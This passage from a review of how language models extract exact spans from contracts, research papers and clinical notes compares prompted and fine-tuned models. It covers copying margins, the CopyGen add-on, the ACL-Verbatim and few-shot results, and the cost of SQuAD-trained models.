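| Qwen3-8B, trained on the task | 96.5 | 94.5 | 97.8 | 90.0 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied long meaningless strings almost perfectly, so an inability to copy cannot explain why it failed on 44% of the contracts. It more likely misjudged where clauses start and end or how to format them in the JSON. Training results support this explanation, since Qwen3-8B's score rose from 16.3 to 96.5 after one pass through 658 contract examples. That is enough text to learn an output format and a rule for clause boundaries, but very little for learning legal language.

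The researchers also looked at how copying goes wrong. At each step the model scores every token in its vocabulary, and they define the margin as

margin = score of the next token in the source − highest score of any other token

Margins tend to be large and positive when a model copies correctly. Errors cluster near zero, where a slight preference for another token makes the model drift from the source, or a slight preference for the source makes it keep copying past the point where it should stop. In one case, a model copying a laboratory procedure stopped after the first sentence because the margin for the first word of the next sentence was negative.

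Zhang and colleagues built a small add-on, CopyGen, that intervenes at these points. Once the model's output matches a stretch of the source, CopyGen proposes a longer stretch, checks it token by token with a learned correction to the margin, and keeps the part that passes. It raised Qwen3-8B's score from 77.2 to 86.2 on articles and from 16.3 to 34.8 on contracts. When CopyGen was trained only on articles and code, the contract score did not change. When articles were the unseen field instead, their score still rose by eight points. CopyGen therefore has to learn something about the contract task from contract examples. The test can't show whether that is the legal text or the JSON, because only the contracts have both.

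### Research papers and patients' notes

Nobody seems to have published span scores on COVID-QA for models from 2025 or 2026. Sengupta and colleagues tested only one BioASQ question. GPT-4's answer was close to the reference, and GPT-3.5 reworded it. The recent evidence on science and medicine comes from other tasks.

In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of prompted models with small trained extractors. They paired 20 search queries with 100 passages from papers on language processing and marked by hand the spans that would help the searcher. They found no such spans in 53 of the passages. The small models tag each token as evidence or not, so they can return several spans.

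| Extractor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, trained on these papers | 65.4 | 45.4 | 53.6 |
| GLM-5, prompted | 44.5 | 53.8 | 48.7 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B, prompted for whole paragraphs | 39.4 | 57.4 | 46.7 |
| Mistral Small, prompted for whole paragraphs | 34.2 | 73.0 | 46.6 |
| Provence, general-purpose extractor | 27.6 | 45.7 | 34.4 |
| Zilliz, general-purpose extractor | 47.0 | 22.1 | 30.1 |

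The prompted models beat the two small extractors that had not been trained on these papers but lost to the one that had. That extractor has 150 million parameters and learned from about 21,000 examples labelled only by Qwen, yet it outscored Qwen by seven points. Its advantage came from returning nothing more often. It did so for 60 of the 100 passages, compared with 35 for the Mistral version in the table.

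The small model's five-point lead over GLM-5 on 20 queries is weak evidence, and the researchers chose its decision threshold by its score on the same 100 passages. They also did the annotation themselves and found it subjective. For one query, they marked a single sentence in one paper and most of a section in another, and a prompted model can't predict which of these is wanted.

Smaller prompted models score lower in biomedical tests. *BioDivergence* (2026) reports that simple word-matching and search methods beat zero-shot Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B at picking the supporting span out of a claim, although the two models wrote good explanations of why studies disagreed. In *PubMedCausal* (2026), most models scored below an F1 of 50 at extracting cause and effect from biomedical text. Training did not solve the problem and made Mistral-7B worse, so the large gains from task training on contracts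 do not extend to every specialist task.

The ArchEHR-QA 2026 competition, on questions from patients about their own clinical notes, avoids the copying problem by having systems return sentence numbers, which the scoring compares strictly with the reference (*Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026)). Conventions still matter, because the system has to find the minimal set of supporting sentences (*UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026)), and an extra sentence that is merely relevant lowers precision. *BIT.UA-AAUBS at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) reports that a team that relied entirely on prompting came first in the related subtask of linking each sentence of a clinician's answer to its evidence. General models can therefore win on clinical text, though the ranking does not show how many links they missed.

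### Giving the model a few examples

If much of the remaining error comes from unstated conventions, a few solved examples in the prompt should help. In *LLM-Based Information Extraction to Support Scientific Literature Research and Publication Workflows*, Ateia, Kruschwitz and colleagues (2025) tried this on 122 papers about business process management. They gave the models three complete papers with hand-written answers, to bring the models' answers closer to the annotators' style. Scores are out of 100, first without examples and then with them.

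| Model | Choosing a category | Yes/no | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 21.9 → 24.9 | 51.4 → 59.4 | 88.7 → 86.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18.3 → 24.6 | 39.0 → 33.0 | 88.3 → 89.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 17.1 → 18.0 | 34.5 → 14.8 | 88.1 → 89.7 |

The gains are small, and the yes/no scores of both Gemini models fell. Ateia and colleagues suspect that the examples biased the models towards one answer. They propose that examples teach the annotators' style, but the scores barely show this, and the free-text measure compares meaning, so it would hardly detect a change of style. The answers were also short summaries and labels instead of marked spans.

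Training a model on several hundred examples improves its accuracy much more than putting three in the prompt, at least when the output has a fixed form. *How Small Can You Go?* (2026) tested models on extracting merchant details from financial transactions. Without training, Qwen 3.5 4B had an F1 of 75.8 on individual fields but got only 47.3% of whole records exactly right. Training raised the F1 to 96.6 and the share of exactly correct records to 91.7%. The second score rose more than twice as much as the first, as one would expect if the untrained model had often understood the record but written it in the wrong form.

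### How far the problem has changed

Without labelled legal data, a SQuAD-trained model fails almost completely on contracts, but a strong prompted model finds most of the clauses. The best prompted models of early 2026 come within a few points of a model trained for the task. More powerful models have come out since these tests, so current performance is probably better. The remaining errors are mostly about where a clause ends, whether the contract has one at all, and exact wording. The improvement on medical text is less certain, because the recent tests use different tasks and often small models.

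None of these studies measures how much of the remaining error is due to the specialist field itself. To measure that, researchers would have to give the same model everyday and specialist passages of equal length, with the same instructions and the same kind of answer. Sengupta and colleagues came closest, but they used weak models and gave them no instructions.

SQuAD-trained models are still in use. Five of the ten that Štefánik and colleagues examined in 2025 were among the most downloaded on Hugging Face. They run on an ordinary computer, which matters to law firms that may not send a client's contract to an outside company, and they give the exact location of each answer in the document. Their lower price matters less than it did, since Liu and colleagues put the cost of running GPT-4.1 on all of CUAD's test questions at about $50, or 50 cents a contract. SQuAD-trained models are still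 a reasonable choice for tasks like SQuAD, with short passages and short factual answers. In specialist fields, the small models that now compete with prompted ones, such as the ModernBERT extractor in Recski and colleagues' test, were trained on documents from the field, often with labels from a large model.
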